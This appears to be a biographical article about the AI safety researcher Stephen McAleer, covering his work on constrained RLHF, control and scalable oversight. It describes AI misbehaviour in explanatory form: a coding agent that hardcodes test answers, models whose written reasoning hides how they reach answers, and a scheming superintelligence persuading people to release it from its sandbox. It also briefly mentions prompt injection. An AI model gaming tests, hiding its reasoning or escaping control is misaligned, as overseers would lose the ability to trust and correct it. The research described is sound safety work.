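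In an appendix, Kim and colleagues wrote that future models acting on computers might set off "catastrophic runaway chains of events", especially if the economy came to depend on them. They also warned of cyberattacks and of prompt injection, in which text an agent reads contains hidden instructions. They wanted researchers to discuss how they could coordinate to slow down highly disruptive technology if necessary.

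### The first alignment papers

Later in 2023, McAleer co-wrote two papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The more technical one, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024), studied a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. McAleer is the last of its seven authors, who also include Sandholm.

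Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People rank a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. But the reward model only approximates what people want, so past a certain point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. They may become long-winded, for example, or include invented facts that sound expert.

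Developers often add together the scores of several reward models that measure different qualities, which makes the problem harder to control. Each model stops being a useful guide above a different score, which Moskovitz and colleagues call its proxy point. A fixed weighting can push one score past its proxy point while another is still too low.

The team studied this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, whose task was to write the next line in everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. To find the proxy points, the team trained the model on each reward separately and noted the score at which a broader measure of quality began to fall. Because the two rewards affect each other, the team also estimated the best pair of scores to aim for.

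In the most successful version of the method, the language model stays as close as possible to its original behaviour while bringing each reward to its proxy point:

maximise −KL(π, π₀) subject to v_i(π) = θ_i for every reward i.

KL(π, π₀) measures how far the trained model π has moved from the original model π₀, v_i is its average score on reward i, and θ_i is that reward's proxy point. During training, the program adjusts a weight μ_i for each reward and works with the combined objective

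−KL(π, π₀) + Σ μ_i (v_i(π) − θ_i).

Training updates the language model to increase this quantity and the weights to reduce it. If a score is too low, its weight rises and training puts more emphasis on that reward. If the score is too high, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down.

This makes training a contest between the model and the weights, much like the zero-sum games McAleer had been studying. In simple cases, theory guarantees only that the averages over training converge, as with CFR, not that the final model and weights do. The guarantee is even weaker for a neural network.

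This version scored slightly higher than one that treated the proxy points as minimum scores, and both beat standard RLHF. Each approach had ten preliminary runs to choose its settings. Moving the targets 10% up or down worsened the results, which supports the idea that proxy points are the right place to stop. The method also held up better than standard RLHF when training lasted three times as long.

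The experiments were small, and no people judged the replies. "Quality" was an average of other automatic measures, so the study shows that the method can stop one set of imperfect scores from damaging another. The method also needs at least occasional access to the real measure of quality, which is expensive if people have to provide it. The team found a way to adjust the targets during a single training run, which saves a lot of computing but still requires that access.

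*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a reward model built from a large language model. It used only one reward, so it did not test balancing several. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the underlying problem, reward hacking, as a central concern in RLHF.

The other paper, *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), is a broad survey. McAleer is nineteenth of its 24 authors, so it is weak evidence of his own views. The survey divides the field into training systems to be aligned and checking and governing them afterwards. It also covers scalable oversight, or methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided.

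## Safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, mentoring and public views

After the 2023 papers on alignment, McAleer left academia to do safety research at OpenAI. He was there by 4 January 2025, the date of a post that Kevin Okemwa quoted on the technology site Windows Central. Okemwa called him OpenAI's "safety research agent", which looks like a garbled version of "AI agent safety researcher", the description in *AI #99* (2025), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. McAleer probably changed jobs after March 2024, when the survey still listed him at Carnegie Mellon. He could have moved a little earlier, since academic papers sometimes carry an old affiliation.

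McAleer probably moved from OpenAI to Anthropic between January 2025 and June 2026. In June 2026, his profile on the MATS website listed Anthropic at the top, but the biography below it still described him as "currently a researcher at OpenAI". MATS seems to have updated the heading but not the biography, and it gives neither a date nor a reason for the move.

MATS also doesn't name any paper or product that McAleer worked on at either company. It says only that his research at OpenAI was on how to "align and control superintelligence". Control is separate from alignment and means limiting the harm an AI system can do if alignment has failed.

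### Mentoring at MATS

Participants in MATS join a "stream", a group that works with one or more mentors. Mentors usually suggest projects and give regular advice, and participants do most of the research. Not all mentors work at AI companies. SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a contributor's biography from a conference in Singapore, describes a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads a stream. McAleer belongs to a stream named after Anthropic, and his profile lists four areas of focus.

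| Area | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Control | Limiting the harm an AI system can do even if its aims are wrong |
| Model organisms | Deliberately giving a model a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, in order to study it |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a system to find its weaknesses |
| Scheming and deception | Studying whether AI systems hide their real aims from the people who train or supervise them |

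The profile also lists his project interests as monitoring and control of coding agents, scalable oversight, tests and remedies for scheming, adversarial training, and reward hacking and deception in agents. The same biography still placed him at OpenAI, so he may have written the list before he moved.

Coding agents write and run software, often taking far more actions than a person could read. One general approach is to have another program monitor them and pass suspicious actions to people. Both missing harmful actions and flagging harmless ones cause problems. If agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, people have a thousand false alarms to check every day and may start approving them without looking.

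### Checking work that people can't check alone

Scalable oversight addresses a similar shortage of human attention and expertise. One method is debate, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as two models arguing while a human judges which argument is more compelling. Suppose a person needs to know whether a program with 100,000 lines of code has a security flaw. One model claims it does and points to a specific line. The other replies that an earlier check makes the line harmless, so the person has to examine only a few lines.

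Debate of this kind is a two-player zero-sum game. Its supporters hope that honest argument is the best strategy, because an opponent can expose false claims. The main doubt is whether this holds when the models are much better at arguing than the judge is at spotting bad arguments. In McAleer's 2023 study of computer tasks, models often criticised correct answers, and a judge would have to recognise such criticism as wrong.

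*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists process-based supervision, which rewards correct steps of reasoning as well as correct final answers. This seems safer, because a model that reached the right answer for a bad reason would earn less reward. Mowshowitz's newsletter records a disagreement about the method between Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kidd expected reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning to amount to process-based supervision, and so to be "inherently safer" than rewarding results.

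Kokotajlo thought the opposite. He said that such training already depended heavily on results, and that mixing the two kinds of reward was less safe than rewarding results alone because it would make the written reasoning less faithful. A model could learn to write reasoning that earns a high grade while reaching its answer some other way, and its supervisors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence about what it is doing. Mowshowitz thought this could plausibly happen by default, but that more careful training might avoid it.

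### Agents that game the score

Reward hacking, which McAleer had studied in a small chatbot, takes a different form in agents. For example, a coding agent might be asked to write a program that sorts lists, and earn a point for each of ten tests the program passes. It could write a program that recognises the ten test lists and prints stored answers, which would score ten out of ten but fail on almost any other list.

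The chatbot study dealt with reward hacking by holding each score at the level where it stopped being a good guide to quality. That method is unlikely to help here, because an honest program and a cheating one can both score ten. The developers need a better test or a way to see how the agent earned its points. An expert quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) warned that this kind of test-gaming could lead to "full-blown AI doom scenarios in the future" if developers don't fix it. The expert also said that companies give outside testers access to their private models voluntarily, so the testers have to stay on good terms with the companies.

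McAleer is also interested in adversarial training, which is meant to make monitors and reward models harder to fool. For a reward model, researchers might search for bad answers that it scores highly, have people give them lower ratings, and retrain it on the corrected ratings. They then repeat the search on the new version.

This resembles the game-solving work of his PhD. A reward model trained only on the latest bad answers may no longer recognise earlier ones, much as best responses cycle in rock-paper-scissors. Keeping a collection of old failures might help, as keeping old strategies does in double oracle and PSRO. The analogy is inexact because a reward model also has to be accurate on ordinary answers. MATS doesn't mention whether McAleer has applied his game algorithms to this problem, so the connection is only plausible.

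### Views before OpenAI

McAleer was already discussing the risks of AI in June 2018, when UC Irvine interviewed him about the Rubik's Cube. He worried about autonomous weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and job losses from automation. He wanted countries to develop norms and rules for using the new technologies. In the United States, he wanted schools that prepare children for lifelong learning, fewer barriers to higher education, and training for people who suddenly lost their jobs to automation.

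He was also "extremely optimistic" about AI in science and technology. He saw molecular design and drug discovery as the same type of search problem as the cube. At the time he was working on predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. He hoped that reinforcement learning without human data would eventually handle problems "too complex for humans to think about". That prospect also creates the difficulty that scalable oversight addresses, because people can't easily check the answer to a problem they can't think through.

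In 2018, McAleer worried mainly about how people would use AI and how it would affect employment. The 2023 paper on computer tasks added the possibility of runaway behaviour by the systems themselves. By January 2025, he was publicly asking how anyone could control a superintelligence.

### The superintelligence posts

In the post of 4 January 2025, McAleer wrote that he "kinda" missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". Okemwa took this to mean that OpenAI might already know how. The wording does imply that, but it is weak evidence of what the company knew, because it is a single sentence that gives no method or date.

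Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI employees who posted about superintelligence were sincere. He read their posts as claims that they knew how to build it and were on a path to doing so soon, not as hints that the company already had it. He added that they were biased and could well be wrong, but had important information that outsiders lacked.

In another post, McAleer called controlling superintelligence "a short-term research agenda". Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, told him to stop trying to "enslave the machine god". McAleer replied that an "enslaved god is the only good future".

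Shear thought the plan would end badly whether or not it worked. If it succeeded, an error-prone human would control a godlike superintelligence and soon end the world by asking it for the wrong thing. If it failed, which he considered more likely, the superintelligence would have learned that humans were its enemies.

Mowshowitz took the first danger seriously. He thought OpenAI was leaning towards a system that follows instructions too literally, like a djinn granting wishes, and that this could be fatal, though there was still time to change course. He rejected the second part of Shear's argument, saying that a superintelligence's treatment of people would probably not depend much on whether they had tried to control it. He thought the argument treated a superintelligence like a petulant child out for revenge. He also argued that if a system that does exactly what people ask is dangerous,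 one that does something else is even more dangerous.

He also doubted that McAleer meant "enslaved" literally, and hoped that McAleer was describing a superintelligence that acts largely on human preferences, however that comes about. This is a generous reading, since McAleer had repeated Shear's word without qualifying it, but short replies on social media are poor evidence of someone's considered position.

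McAleer was less confident about how control would work. He later asked how people were supposed to control a scheming superintelligence when, even with a perfect monitor, it might persuade them to let it out of its sandbox, the closed environment where it runs. Thirteen hours later he joked that nobody seemed to know and that he had set aside some time on Monday.

### Is scheming the right problem?

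Mowshowitz's newsletter also covers a dispute about whether researchers pay too much attention to scheming. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that highly capable AI could cause extinction in many ways, while most research focuses on a few narrow stories. He thought the scheming story had spread largely because people can easily imagine makeshift ways to prevent it. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

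Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, disagreed. He thought scheming was the main threat from the first AI systems to pose a substantial risk of misalignment. He said most of the other problems on Wentworth's list were easier to patch.

Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Wentworth. He accepted that each of the other problems might be fixed separately, but thought they all came from one general problem that would keep causing new ones. McAleer's project list is closer to Shlegeris's priorities, though it covers more than scheming. An agent can game its tests without hiding any long-term aim, and scalable oversight is useful even when a model is mistaken rather than deceptive.

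### Replies in January 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also made bold claims that month. He wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He expected that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. He had also suggested that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (3,000 days is a little over eight years).

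Some readers concluded that OpenAI already had AGI. Beatrice Nolan's *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (2025) traces the rumours to employees' teasers and a post by the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen suggested that OpenAI's new reasoning models could produce training data for stronger ones, and that one of the next two models might be able to automate AI research.

On 20 January, Altman complained that the hype was "out of control again" and told fans to cut their expectations by "100x". He wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month. A few days earlier, Noam Brown, a leading researcher at the company, had written that there were good reasons for optimism but that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". Brown thought that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, "represents a new scaling paradigm", meaning a new way to improve AI by using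 more computing power. But he said the company was still at an early stage with it and had not reached superintelligence.

Nolan doesn't mention McAleer. Altman's denial is compatible with McAleer's post, because a company can know how to build something before it has built it. Brown's remark is harder to reconcile with the post, because it is compatible with having a promising general approach but not a complete method.

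The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, doubted that the approach was sound. Replying to Altman's claim about AGI, he complained that language models still produced inaccurate news summaries, fictional sources and bad advice, despite many promises to the contrary. He did not rule out that AGI was near, but had yet to see "a principled solution to even one of these longstanding problems".

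Marcus also predicted that by the end of 2025, AI would have replaced less than 10% of the workforce and agents would still be far from reliable. Mowshowitz thought the first prediction was too easy, since replacing even a much smaller share in a single year would have been a dramatic change. He agreed that agents would be far from reliable outside narrow tasks, but expected them to be reliable enough to be quite useful.

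When they were writing, some AI companies were reportedly having trouble improving their models, and people in the industry disagreed about whether progress had hit a limit. Progress since then has strongly supported the view that it would continue. By September 2026, the prospect of models teaching themselves to become more capable appeared "ever closer to reality", according to *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune.
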